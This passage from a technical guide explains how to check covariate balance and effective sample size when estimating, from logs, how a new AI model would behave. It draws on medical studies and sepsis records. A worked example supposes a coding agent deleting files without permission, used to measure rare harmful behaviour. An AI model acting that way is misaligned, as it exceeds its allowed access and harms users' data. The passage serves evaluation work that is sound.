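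Their remedy is to reject a study only if a difference is significantly greater than 0.1, after correcting for the number of covariates. They simulated databases of 250 to 4,000 people with 1,000 covariates. The usual rule rejected every database with fewer than 4,000 people, even when nothing was wrong. With the new rule, studies of treatments that had no effect wrongly found an effect 5.4% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, and 14% of the time in the worst case. *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on medical records for six pairs of drugs. Although the adjustment had removed much of the bias for most pairs, the usual rule rejected every study in which each site had 4,000 patients or fewer, a problem the new rule did not have.

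Hripcsak and colleagues justify the more lenient rule by pointing out that a small study has a wide confidence interval, so a moderate bias rarely changes its conclusion. This argument fails when analysts combine many small studies. In their simulation, at some moderate levels of confounding, checking each database separately and then pooling the estimates almost always led to false findings. An operator who checks each day's log should therefore also check the combined log.

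The new rule also accepts weights when there is too little data to judge them. A stricter rule accepts the weights only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the limit, rejects them only if the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise requires more data. With a limit of 0.1 and a 95% interval, accepting the weights requires at least 770 effective records in each group, even if the observed difference is zero.

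A statistically significant difference should be interpreted differently if the operator recorded the propensities rather than fitting them. Fitted propensities are nearly always slightly wrong, so a medical study with enough data will find some imbalance. Recorded propensities should be exactly right, so a significant difference of 0.012 suggests a fault in the software or the log. The fault is worth finding even if this difference is harmless, because it may do more damage elsewhere.

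### How imbalance becomes bias

Suppose the outcome after a given action is a linear function of the covariates, and βⱼ is the change in the outcome when covariate j increases by one. Let Δⱼ be the covariate's weighted mean among records with that action, minus its mean in the population of interest. The error in the estimated average outcome is then

β₁ · Δ₁ + β₂ · Δ₂ + … + βⱼ · Δⱼ.

If one standard deviation of a covariate changes the rate of giving up by 20 percentage points, an imbalance of 0.1 standard deviations causes an error of two points. If it changes the rate by one point, the same imbalance causes an error of 0.1 points. Errors from different covariates can add up or cancel.

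The difference is greatest for rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a coding agent runs on one of two models, which a router chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the task. The operator wants to know how often the agent would delete files without permission if the second model handled every task. In 1% of tasks, the agent has administrator rights. The second model deletes files in 5% of these tasks and in 0.05% of the others, so the true rate is

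0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% = 0.0995%,

or about 10 in 10,000 tasks. Now suppose that, because of faulty propensities, tasks with administrator rights make up 1% of the first model's weighted tasks but only 0.3% of the second's. The standardised difference is 0.087, which passes the usual limit. But the estimated rate is

0.003 × 5% + 0.997 × 0.05% = 0.065%,

or 6.5 in 10,000, so the second model looks about a third safer than it is.

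Suppose also that half of all tasks are in English, but 56% of the second model's tasks are after weighting. The standardised difference is 0.12, which is over the usual limit. If the second model deletes files in 0.11% of English tasks and 0.09% of the others, this imbalance adds only 0.06 × 0.02%, or about 0.1 in 10,000, to its estimated deletion rate. That is about one-thirtieth of the distortion from the covariate that is within the limit.

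If the operator instead tolerates an error of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, dividing that by the effect of administrator rights, 4.95%, gives a limit of 0.2 percentage points. Tasks with administrator rights must then make up between 0.8% and 1.2% of the second model's weighted tasks. For English, which has an effect of 0.02%, the limit is 50 percentage points.

Checking the stricter limit takes less data than estimating the harm, because tasks with administrator rights are ten times as common as deletions. With 9,500 effective records, the 95% interval for the share of tasks with administrator rights is about ±0.2 percentage points. The interval for the deletion rate is still about ±6 in 10,000.

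Setting these limits requires estimating each covariate's effect, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Blocked attempts at the same behaviour, or results from deliberate testing, may provide more data. Many statisticians also object to using outcomes when judging weights, because an analyst could adjust the weights until the answer looks right. Estimating the effects from an older log, or from sessions set aside for this purpose, largely avoids that problem.

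### Why one tolerance does not fit every problem

*How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (Kaul and Kim, 2025) studies methods that choose weights to balance the covariates instead of calculating the weights from propensities. These methods make the weights as equal as possible while keeping every imbalance below a tolerance. A low tolerance reduces bias but may require a few records to have very large weights. An operator who truncates weights faces the same trade-off.

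Kaul and Kim start from the linear formula for the error. If the absolute effects of all the covariates add up to at most k, the error is at most

k · (largest imbalance + C · log d / √n),

where d is the number of covariates, n the number of records and C a constant. The second term is there because the target means are themselves estimates. This bound suggests that tighter balance is always better, since it ignores the cost of uneven weights. They therefore derive a more complicated bound that also depends on how far the weights are from equal and how much the outcomes vary. Their algorithm minimises this bound, so the data determine the trade-off. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the error is no larger than the bound. The proof assumes that the outcome is an exact linear function of the covariates and that k is known.

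They also designed two simulations to make any fixed tolerance fail. In one, the population consists of two equally large groups. Treatment changes the outcome by +1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so the average effect is zero. But 95% of treated people belong to the first group, so the estimated effect without weights is 0.9. The correct weights are 0.53 for the first group and 10 for the second. They reduce the effective sample size to 19% of the treated group's size, but an algorithm that avoids such uneven weights gets the wrong answer.

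In the other simulation, 5% of people have covariates exactly equal to the population averages. Treatment raises the outcome by 1 for them and lowers it by about 0.05 for everyone else, so the average effect is again zero. Giving all the weight to this 5% produces perfect balance but an estimated effect of 1, because the outcome is not linear. Equal weights give nearly the right answer. Settings that worked well in one simulation worked badly in the other, but Kaul and Kim's algorithm did well in both.

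Its results on real data were less decisive. The algorithm predicted a risk ratio of 0.87 for a trial comparing two diabetes drugs, which found 0.98 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.14). An earlier study had predicted 0.91 by matching patients on their propensities, with more than ten times as much data. Kaul and Kim also had to discard covariates that were zero for over half the patients, because balancing worked poorly with the full set. This left 208 of 12,900 covariates. In the coding example, the same rule would discard administrator rights, the covariate that matters most.

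### Eight measures of imbalance compared

The standardised difference is only one measure of imbalance. Adenyo and colleagues compared eight measures by how well they explain the error in an estimated treatment effect. They used ten scenarios, including the basic one from the previous section, and each had two treatment times and 1,000 datasets. Nine scenarios had 10,000 people per dataset and one had 1,000. The researchers analysed every dataset without weights and with five kinds of weights, which gave 6,000 results per scenario.

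For each result they averaged the imbalance of the first covariates at the first treatment, the first covariates at the second treatment, and the second covariates at the second treatment. They then fitted a regression that predicts the error from these three averages and their squares. The table shows how much of the variation in the error each measure explained in four of the scenarios. The last column is the error that the regression predicts for the basic scenario when there is no imbalance, which should be close to zero.

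| Measure | What it compares | Basic scenario | 1,000 people | Large imbalance, no effect on outcome | Small imbalance, strong effect on outcome | Predicted error without imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | Means | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Standardised difference | Means, in standard deviations | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| Overlap coefficient | Shared area under two density curves | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.54 | −11.24 |
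| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest gap between cumulative distributions | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| Lévy distance | Largest square that fits between them | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| Mahalanobis balance | All means together, allowing for correlations | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| C-statistic | How well a model can tell the groups apart | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.38 | −0.09 |
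| General weighted difference | Means, squares and products of covariates | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.61 | −0.08 |

The other six scenarios varied the share of people treated, the strength of confounding, the shape of the relationships and the role of some covariates. Six of the measures explained between 87% and 94% of the variation in each scenario. The overlap coefficient explained 81% to 90%, and the C-statistic only 57% to 63%.

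Adenyo and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis balance, mainly because its predicted error when there was no imbalance was closest to zero. It also gives one number for all the covariates measured at the same time. But the evidence for preferring it is thin, because it explained about as much variation as the simpler measures. Even in a scenario with redundant covariates, included to show the advantage of allowing for correlations, it explained 87% of the variation, compared with 88% for the standardised difference.

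For uncorrelated covariates, the Mahalanobis balance is the sum of the squared standardised differences. Adenyo and colleagues propose a limit of p × 0.01, which is the sum when each of p covariates is at the usual limit of 0.1. With 20 covariates the limit is 0.2, so a single covariate could differ by √0.2, or 0.45 standard deviations, if the others were balanced. With 200 effective records in each group, even correct weights produce an average value of about p × 0.01 by chance, which is right at the limit. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how large the value can be before the bias becomes unacceptable.

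They expected all the measures to do poorly in two scenarios, because no measure accounts for the covariates' effects on the outcome. In the first, the covariates strongly influenced treatment but had no effect on the outcome. Without weights, the average standardised difference was 0.62 at the first treatment and 0.68 at the second, but the average error was only 0.02. Weighting reduced both differences to 0.08 but increased the error to 0.08, probably because the weights were very uneven.

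In the second scenario, the covariates had little effect on treatment but strongly affected the outcome. The average standardised difference was only 0.05 without weights, but the error was 0.23, close to the 0.29 in the basic scenario, where the differences were about 0.3. The Mahalanobis balance was 0.04, which passes the proposed limit of 0.06 for six covariates. The simulation's settings suggest that nearly all of that 0.04 came from one covariate with a standardised difference of about 0.2. Adenyo and colleagues recommend looking at individual covariates only if the overall measure fails, so an analyst following their advice would have missed this covariate.

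### Choosing covariates when the inputs are text

A conversation has no ready-made covariates, so the most direct approach is to label features that could affect both the system's choice and the outcome, such as the topic, the language, signs of frustration or the permissions an agent has. People or another model can do the labelling, but they must see only the history before the action. If they also see the reply, it may influence their labels and create an imbalance unrelated to the weights.

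Labelling errors hide part of an imbalance. If a labeller recognises 90% of frustrated users and mislabels 10% of calm ones, a true difference of five percentage points will be measured as four. The limit should be a fifth lower to compensate.

Labels cover only features that somebody thought of. An embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a text, can capture others. But the numbers have no obvious meaning, and most may have nothing to do with the outcome. Kaul and Kim warn that irrelevant or corrupted features can determine the largest imbalance. It is better to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the embedding, using a separate part of the log, and check the balance of its prediction. If the model is linear, the imbalance in its prediction is the sum of effects times imbalances from the formula above, so it estimates the bias directly.

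A third approach is to train a classifier, using inverse-propensity weights, to guess the action from the history. If the weights are correct, no classifier can do better than chance on new data. The operator should train it on some users' sessions and test it on others', using the weights in both steps. Leaving them out of the test might explain why the C-statistic performed poorly. In the basic scenario, truncated weights reduced the average standardised difference at the first treatment from 0.32 to 0.11, but the C-statistic did not change. An unweighted C-statistic depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, and a model fitted with the truncated weights may still rank them in the same order.

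A classifier can find combinations of features that nobody labelled, but it is not sensitive to rare ones. In the file-deletion example, the two models' weighted tasks differ only in how often they involve administrator rights, which is 1% in one group and 0.3% in the other. The best possible classifier would be right 50.35% of the time, averaged over the two groups. If its other guesses are random, distinguishing this from chance takes about 39,000 effective records in each group, while comparing the labelled feature directly takes about 1,000. It is therefore better to use labels for known risks and a classifier to look for unknown ones.

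### Setting limits for many comparisons

With two possible actions per turn, a ten-turn session has 1,023 possible action histories, counted across all its turns (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). Checking 20 covariates within each history requires 20,460 comparisons. Even if the weights are correct, about 1,000 of these comparisons will be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. A result must then be 4.7 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2. The larger problem is that each comparison has little data. If 100,000 sessions divide evenly among the histories, each history at turn 10 has about 195 sessions, or 98 per action. The standard error is 0.14 even before weighting, so the check can detect only differences of about 0.67 or more.

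The test described in the previous section pools the histories at each turn, which leaves only 200 comparisons. The threshold falls to 3.7 standard errors, and a difference of 0.023 is detectable at turn 10 if all sessions have equal weight. In practice, the weights become more uneven as sessions get longer, which makes later turns harder to check. Marginal stabilised weights allow similar pooling in medical studies. Adenyo and colleagues needed 77 checks for their statin data instead of 22,528.

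Bonferroni limits are stricter than necessary when covariates are correlated, as features of text usually are. If propensities were recorded, the operator can calculate a more accurate limit by simulation, an approach similar to one Austin proposed for matched patients. For a given turn, the operator keeps every history as it is, draws new actions from the recorded probabilities, repeats all the tests and records the largest result in standard errors. After 1,000 repetitions, the limit is the value that 99.5% of these largest results fall below. If the propensities are correct, the largest result from the real log should exceed this limit only 0.5% of the time. Using such a limit at each of ten turns keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

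The limit for bias should depend on the decision the estimate will inform. Suppose the operator will reject a candidate if it raises the share of users who give up by more than two percentage points, and will tolerate half a point of error from faulty weights. If frustration raises a user's chance of giving up from 30% to 80%, the weighted share of frustrated users can be wrong by at most one point. The share of users who speak a given language could be wrong by up to 25 points if language changes the chance of giving up by only two points.

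These limits treat each covariate as if it were the only one out of balance. For a single decision, the test by action measures the combined error if its covariate is the predicted outcome times the candidate's probability, as described earlier. Adding the results for all actions gives an estimate of the bias. If this is 0.1 points with a margin of ±0.2, the weights pass the half-point limit. If it is 0.9 ± 0.2, they fail. If it is 0.1 ± 0.9, the log is too small to tell. Subtracting the estimated bias from the original estimate gives what Dudík and colleagues call a doubly robust estimate, which is correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

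The operator should write down the covariates, their estimated effects, the tolerated error and the number of tests before looking at any balance results. Otherwise it is too easy to drop a covariate that fails, or to raise the limit on its imbalance. The operator should also decide in advance what to do if the log is too small to show whether the imbalance is within the limits, such as collecting another week of data or running a small live trial.

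## Why the check weakens in long sessions

Each turn multiplies a session's cumulative weight by another ratio, so small differences between the candidate and the logging system build up. After enough turns, a few sessions carry nearly all the weight, and comparing covariates among those few mostly measures chance. This can happen even in a log of 100,000 sessions.

### How quickly the data run out

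The logarithm of a cumulative weight W is the sum of the logarithms of its ratios. If these are independent and normal, the sum is normal too. Call its mean μ and its variance v. Then

E[W] = e^(μ + v/2)

E[W²] = e^(2μ + 2v).

Correct weights average 1, so μ = −v/2 and the second line equals e^v. The effective sample size is about E[W]² / E[W²] times the number of sessions, which makes the effective share of the data

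e^(−v).

If the log ratio of each token has a standard deviation of 0.1, the log weight of a 500-token reply has variance v = 500 × 0.01 = 5, and a million such replies have an effective sample size of about 6,700. If each turn of a session adds 0.2 to the variance, the effective sample size is 13.5% of the number of sessions after ten turns and 0.005% after fifty. At fifty turns, the median weight is 0.007, and the highest-weighted sessions, about one in 1,300, together hold half of the total weight.

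The example of the assistant that refuses plain and borderline requests shows the same decline without assuming normality. The squared weight ratio averages 1.25 for plain requests and 1.375 for borderline ones. If half of the requests at every turn are borderline, regardless of earlier turns, the effective sample size falls to 1/1.3125, or 76%, of its previous value with each turn. It is down to 6.6% of the original after ten turns, and after fifty turns a million sessions have an effective sample size of about one.

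Even an unchanged model loses data this way if the operator scores its text on a different engine. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, compared log probabilities from a standard engine with those from the training software for the same model and found an average difference of 0.0008 per token. Li and colleagues, in their study of training mismatch, measured about 0.02 for an engine that stored the model's numbers in 8 bits. If the log ratios are normally distributed, this average gap is half their variance, which gives the following shares.

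| Source of the difference | Average gap per token | Variance per token | Effective share after 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, standard precision | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 45% |
| The example above | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Same model, 8-bit engine | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0000002% |

The formula probably overstates the effective share. Li and colleagues also tracked a model's token ratios as training moved it away from the version that had written the text. The formula predicted that the effective share would fall below one half when the average log ratio reached −0.35, but it did so at −0.15, because most tokens' probabilities hardly changed and a few changed a lot. Long replies don't smooth this out, because if tokens are independent, the exact share for a reply is the share for one token raised to the power of the number of tokens.

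*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that the weights of long agent sessions can span several orders of magnitude, so a few of them dominate the average.

The previous section put the minimum for accepting weights at about 770 effective records for each action, with a limit of 0.1. With 100,000 sessions, two equally common actions and a variance of 0.2 per turn, an operator can meet this requirement up to turn 21. Meeting it at turn 50 would take about 28 million sessions. The calculated effective sample size may not reveal this shortfall, because the formula never returns less than 1, while the true figure for 10,000 sessions of fifty turns is 0.45. Most logs, like the Criteo data, also lack the most extreme weights, which makes the calculated figure look even better.

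### Testing the propensities without the cumulative weight

The version of the test by action that counts every session equally becomes much more useful in long sessions, because its precision depends only on how many sessions reach the turn being tested.

If small errors in the propensities make the average weight ratio 1.01 instead of 1 at every turn, the cumulative weights average 1.64 after fifty turns, which is a serious error. With 100,000 sessions that all last fifty turns, the average ratio at any one turn has a standard error of about 0.0015, so the unweighted test detects the fault easily. Including the cumulative weight raises the standard error at turn 50 to about 0.2, which is too large for the test to detect the fault.

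An operator can therefore still establish that the propensities are right in long sessions. But correct propensities do not make the estimate precise.

### A balance check on sepsis records

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies the check to a standard problem in medical reinforcement learning. The task is to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for adults with sepsis, and the outcome is death within 90 days. Several research groups had derived treatment policies from records of such patients, but Spear and colleagues found none that had checked covariate balance.

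Each record runs from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 48 hours after it, in at most 18 four-hour steps. Each of the two treatments has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions per step. A simpler version of the data has only the five levels of fluids. Nobody had recorded propensities, so the researchers trained models made of decision trees to predict the dose from the patient's condition.

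They then compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. For each pair of sequences and each covariate, they weighted patients by inverse propensity, took the difference between the two groups' means, and divided it by its standard error. They averaged the results over all pairs, took the median over covariates, and compared that median with the one calculated without weights.

Weighting improved balance on the test data for about the first two steps with 25 actions and about the first four with 5 actions. Both cases have 625 possible sequences (25² and 5⁴), which suggests that the limit came from having too few patients per sequence. On the larger training set, weighting with 25 actions helped for three steps instead of two, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the training set to the size of the test set.

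At later steps, some variances became too large for the computer to store, and the affected pairs dropped out of the average. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the published sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or existing balance measures cannot be used to assess balance over such long sequences.

### How clipping and normalising hide the problem

Spear and colleagues show what happens to the balance statistic when analysts clip the weights, that is, truncate them at a fixed cap. The inverse-propensity weight of a long sequence is one divided by a product of many probabilities. If no action had a propensity above 0.5, every weight is at least 128 after seven steps. With a cap of 100, all patients then have the same weight. Write C for the cap, m₁ and m₀ for the unweighted means in the two groups, and s₁ and s₀ for their standard errors. The statistic becomes

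|C · m₁ − C · m₀| / √(C² · s₁² + C² · s₀²) = |m₁ − m₀| / √(s₁² + s₀²),

which is exactly its value without weights.

Normalising, or dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in its group, has a similar effect when groups are small. With 25 possible actions at each step, there are 15,625 possible sequences after three steps, and many groups therefore contain only one patient. That patient's normalised weight is 1, however large or wrong the original weight was.

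In the sepsis data, the clipped and normalised statistics both suggested that weighting improved balance throughout the 18 steps, though the improvement shrank towards zero at the end. The plain statistic showed balance getting worse after two steps. An analyst who saw only the clipped or normalised version would have been most reassured at the steps where the weights were least reliable. The same could happen with product logs. If a covariate differs by 0.08 standard deviations before weighting, weights that no longer change anything will still pass a check with a limit of 0.1.

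Clipping a candidate's weights can be detected from their mean. When v = 10, a cap of 10 lowers the mean cumulative weight from 1 to 0.30, so the estimate leaves out 70% of what the candidate would do. Normalising afterwards returns the mean to 1, which hides the loss. The operator should therefore record the mean weight after clipping but before normalising.

Some methods for training language models shrink the weights in another way, by taking the geometric mean of a reply's token ratios instead of their product. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this causes a length-dependent bias, since a short and a long reply with the same average log ratio get the same weight even though their true weights differ. In the example with 500 tokens, nearly all of the new weights lie between 0.986 and 1.004, so the effective sample size is almost 100%, but the estimate for the candidate is essentially the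 logging system's own average.

### Which of the sepsis findings survive

The algebra for clipping and normalising holds for any data. The comparison of dose sequences is less sound, because its derivation assumes that earlier doses do not affect patients' conditions. In *Robust Estimation of Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, Imai and Ratkovic confirm that the result from the two-turn example holds for any number of treatments. Correct weights balance a covariate only among people with the same past treatments. If a vasopressor works, patients who received it will have higher blood pressure at the next step, and correct weights should preserve that difference.

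At the first step there are no earlier doses, so the comparison is fair. At the second step, only one in 26 pairs of sequences has the same first dose, so most comparisons from then on mix faults in the weights with effects of the treatment.

Dividing by the standard error causes another problem. With perfect balance and large groups, the result is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.8. Spear and colleagues apply a limit of 0.25 to this statistic, but other researchers had proposed that limit for differences measured in standard deviations. Even with perfect weights, a single comparison would meet it only 20% of the time. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not suit their statistic, so they also compare the weighted and unweighted values.

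But uneven weights distort this comparison too. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients differ by 0.2 standard deviations, so the statistic is 4.5 before weighting. If weighting leaves the difference unchanged but reduces each group's effective sample size to 50, the statistic falls to 1, which looks like a large improvement in balance.

With one patient per sequence, the distortion is in the opposite direction. For covariate values of 60 and 40 and equal weights, the statistic is 20 / √(60² + 40²) = 0.28. If the first patient's weight is a thousand times the second's, the statistic is almost 1, and nearly any other covariate values would give the same result. This may be why the published figures settle near 1 at later steps and why weighting seemed to worsen balance there.

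The propensity models add another uncertainty because the researchers gave rare doses extra weight in training, which normally inflates the predicted probabilities of those doses. If a doctor chooses one of two doses 10% of the time and nothing predicts the choice, a model trained this way gives that dose a probability of 50%. But the basic models scored the same with and without the extra weight, so it may have had little effect.

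The study shows that the raw weighted differences become too large to be useful as sequences lengthen, that the number of usable steps depends on the amount of data, and that the usual ways of limiting the weights can make the check pass when it should fail. It therefore doesn't show that the sepsis policies rest on faulty propensities or hidden causes, or that the check is generally limited to two steps. A fairer test would compare patients with the same earlier doses at each step, or pool them with the turn-by-turn test described earlier.

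### Estimating over fewer turns

The simplest remedy is to ask about a shorter stretch of the session. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* treats each turn as a separate decision and does not claim an unbiased estimate of the long-run result. An operator can also multiply only the last few ratios before an outcome. At a variance of 0.2 per turn, a window of five turns keeps 37% of the data, however long the session is.

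The estimate then describes what would happen if the logging system ran the session and the candidate took over for the last five turns, so it leaves out the effects of the candidate's earlier actions. In the two-turn example, weighting only the second turn would put the share of users who give up at 50% instead of 56%. The balance check can't reveal this error because the remaining ratios are all correct.

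Spear and colleagues tried a related approach. They cut the sepsis records to 2, 5, 8 or 13 steps and trained new propensity models. With 25 actions, weighting improved balance on the test data for three steps in the eight-step records and for two steps in the others. With 5 actions, it improved balance for every step in the two-step and five-step records, and for four steps in the longer ones. Cutting the records mostly removed steps at which the check had already failed.

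An operator who can still change the logging system can avoid the product of ratios by randomising once per session, as with the system prompts discussed earlier.

### Giving each outcome only the ratios it needs

Many sessions produce outcomes along the way, such as a rating after each reply. The operator can then use the refinement by Precup and colleagues, which weights each outcome but leaves out the ratios that come after it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same principle to tokens in training. It weights the learning signal at each token by the product of the ratios up to that token and proves that the result is unbiased.

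The balance check already has this structure, since the test at each turn uses only the turns before it. An operator with the 100,000 sessions above could report outcomes up to turn 21 and withhold the rest. This doesn't help with outcomes that are known only at the end of a session, such as whether the user finished the task.

Dropping the later ratios usually makes an estimate more stable, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that it need not reduce the variance in sessions of limited length. For example, suppose every session gains one point at the first turn and loses it at the second. The total is always zero, so weighting it by r₁ · r₂ gives an estimate of zero every time. Weighting each outcome only by the ratios up to its turn gives r₁ − r₁ · r₂, which is zero only on average.

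### Replacing products with state frequencies

Another way to avoid long products is to ignore the route by which a session reached its current state. A state is a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to what follows. Each session gets the weight

w(s) = share of sessions in state s under the candidate / share in state s under the logging system,

multiplied by the weight ratio of the current action. This w(s) is the average cumulative weight of all the sessions in state s, so differences between routes to the same state no longer add noise. In the two-turn example, if mood is the state, frustrated users get a weight of 1.3 and calm ones 0.8. The effective share of the data before the second action rises from 74% to 94%.

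Liu and colleagues show that these weights are also not guaranteed to have lower variance in sessions of limited length. They derive conditions under which the variance grows only polynomially with session length, while the variance of the full product grows exponentially.

The state is hard to define for conversations. If it is the full transcript, hardly any two sessions share a state, so the ratio is no better than the cumulative weight. A short summary may omit something that matters. The operator also has to estimate how often each state would occur under the candidate, which isn't recorded in any log.

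The estimates allow a new check. For any feature x of the state, the average of w(sₜ) · x(sₜ) should equal the average of

w(sₜ₋₁) · rₜ₋₁ · x(sₜ),

because both are the candidate's average of x at turn t. There is no long product in either, so the check remains precise at late turns. But it can pass when the summary is inadequate. With mood as the state, users who got a refusal at turn 1 make up 55% of the weighted sessions at turn 2, although the candidate would refuse 80%. This is harmless only if the first refusal affects nothing except mood. The operator should compare such omitted features at early turns, where the cumulative weight is still usable.

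### What outcome predictions can add

A doubly robust estimate predicts the outcome with a model and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. If the model explains three quarters of the variance in the outcome, it divides the variance of the estimate by about four. When each turn adds 0.2 to the variance of the log weights, this offsets about seven extra turns (ln 4 / 0.2), which is too few to make the estimate usable for a session of fifty turns.

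Poor weights can make the combined estimate worse than the prediction alone. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared language models and prompts on 4,961 user requests, using a stronger model's scores as the reference. It weighted each reply by the ratio of the whole text's probabilities.

| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Old replies, normalised weights | 38% |
| Old replies, smoothed weights | 47% |
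| Fresh replies, scored by a calibrated judge | 94.4% |
| Fresh replies with a weighted correction from old ones | 94.1% |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the ranking was still no better than chance. The paper attributes this to poor coverage, which it measures as the share of logged replies that fall in a region containing 90% of the candidate's own replies. The region is defined by the per-token probability the candidate assigns to each reply. For candidates that differed from the logging model, coverage was only 19% to 49%, below the 70% minimum the paper recommends. Smoothing cannot add replies that the log lacks. It also forces the mean weight to equal 1, so checking the mean cannot reveal a problem. One candidate was a copy of the logging model, so its weights should all have been equal and its effective sample size 100%. Before smoothing it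 was 26%, which points to errors in the recomputed probabilities.

In their work on time-varying treatments, Li and colleagues add that doubly robust estimates remain unstable when some actions are nearly impossible, and that complex prediction models make it hard to see how the data produced the result. The prediction helps with the balance check because an imbalance matters only if it involves something the prediction gets wrong. But when the weights are nearly useless, the estimate depends on the prediction, and checking the weights cannot show whether the prediction is accurate.

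### Weights fitted to force balance

Some methods fit the weights to achieve balance. Imai and Ratkovic model the probability of each treatment, but choose the model's coefficients to bring the weighted covariates as close to balance as possible. They tested this in simulations with three treatment times and 500 to 5,000 people. When the treatment models had the wrong functional form, conventional weights produced errors that grew with the sample size, while the balance-based weights produced much smaller errors.

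The number of balance conditions grows quickly. For T yes-or-no treatments and J covariates at each time, it is

J · ((T − 1) · 2^T + 1).

Imai and Ratkovic applied the method to negative advertising in 114 US election races. With five weeks of data and twelve covariates, there were 1,548 balance conditions, far more than the number of races, so the weights could satisfy them only approximately. A ten-turn session with 20 covariates would have 184,340 conditions.

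*Residual Balancing* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2018) needs far fewer conditions. It predicts each covariate from the earlier actions and covariates, and keeps the residual, which is the actual value minus the prediction. If 60% of users are frustrated after a refusal, a frustrated user has a residual of 0.4 and a calm one −0.6. Subtracting the prediction removes the earlier refusal's effect on the average, and the residual should then be unrelated to the next action. The method finds weights that make the residuals uncorrelated with later actions and with the predictors, while staying as close as possible to a set of starting weights. With ten turns, 20 covariates and only the previous action as a predictor, this takes about 1,500 conditions.

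Zhou and Wodtke simulated 1,000 people with four covariates and treatment at three times. Conventional weights gave biased and erratic estimates when the covariates strongly predicted treatment, even with correct models. Their own method, residual balancing, was roughly unbiased and more precise. They also tested the methods with distorted covariates, which made the treatment models wrong. With yes-or-no treatments, however, the models that residual balancing uses were still correct, so that comparison favoured it.

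For single decisions, *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, 2017) describes a method that does not use propensities. It chooses weights that minimise the sum of the worst imbalance over a large class of smooth functions of the covariates and a penalty for uneven weights. If a candidate always takes the same action in a given history, conventional weights discard every record with a different action. Kallus's method can use a logged refusal from a history in which the candidate would answer, because it shows how users in similar histories react to refusals.

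| Weights | Records with a nonzero weight | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propensities | 13.6 | −0.005 | 2.209 | 2.209 |
| True propensities, none counted as less than 0.05 | 13.6 | −0.491 | 0.310 | 0.581 |
| Fitted for balance | 90.7 | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.280 |

In this simulated example, the fitted weights had some bias but much less variance. Adding an outcome prediction nearly removed their bias and lowered the typical error to 0.251. With the true propensities, adding the prediction raised the typical error to 4.196. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, also builds weights for single decisions from a flexible model, and reports bias about as low as with inverse propensities and much lower variance.

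As with the adjusted weights described earlier, balance that a method has imposed on a covariate is no evidence about that covariate. Suppose half of all users are frustrated and, independently, half are new. The assistant refuses 20% of the time when a user is both or neither, and 80% of the time when a user is only one. Frustrated users then make up half of the refusals and half of the answers, and so do new users. A method that balances these two covariates will leave all the weights equal, with an effective sample size of 100%. But users who are both frustrated and new make up 10% of the refusals and 40% of the answers. If 90% of them and 30% of everyone else give up, whether or not the assistant refuses, the estimated rates of giving up are 36% after a refusal and 54% after an answer, while the true rate is 45% for both.

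Checking the combination "frustrated and new" would expose the error if the operator had left it out of the fitting. Imai and Ratkovic's method can also be tested on sessions set aside beforehand, because it produces a propensity model that applies to new sessions. That test would not have exposed the error in this example, because both covariates are balanced in any large sample. Kallus's method gives weights only to the records it was fitted to, so they can be tested only on covariates left out of the fitting.

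If the log contains recorded propensities, the operator can use the weights computed from them as the starting point for residual balancing and check how much the method changes them. Small changes are normal because they correct chance imbalances, but large ones suggest a fault in the log or too little data. Sometimes no set of positive weights satisfies all the conditions, which means the log lacks the sessions needed to balance those covariates.

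## When the system's actions change its later inputs

Correct weights can handle feedback, such as a refusal that frustrates a user, if the record contains the whole causal chain and every action in it has a weight. Jackson designed his diagnostics for this situation. Other feedback reaches the system by routes outside the record, and then the balance check can pass even though the estimate is wrong.

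### The same feedback within and between sessions

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines 100 users who each ask an assistant for a routine email. Users who get an unusable draft leave, those who get a usable but generic one ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult. The logging system writes an excellent draft 10% of the time and a generic one 80% of the time, while the candidate writes an excellent draft 80% of the time and a generic one 10% of the time. Both succeed at 90% of routine requests. The logging system succeeds at 30% of difficult requests and the candidate at 70%.

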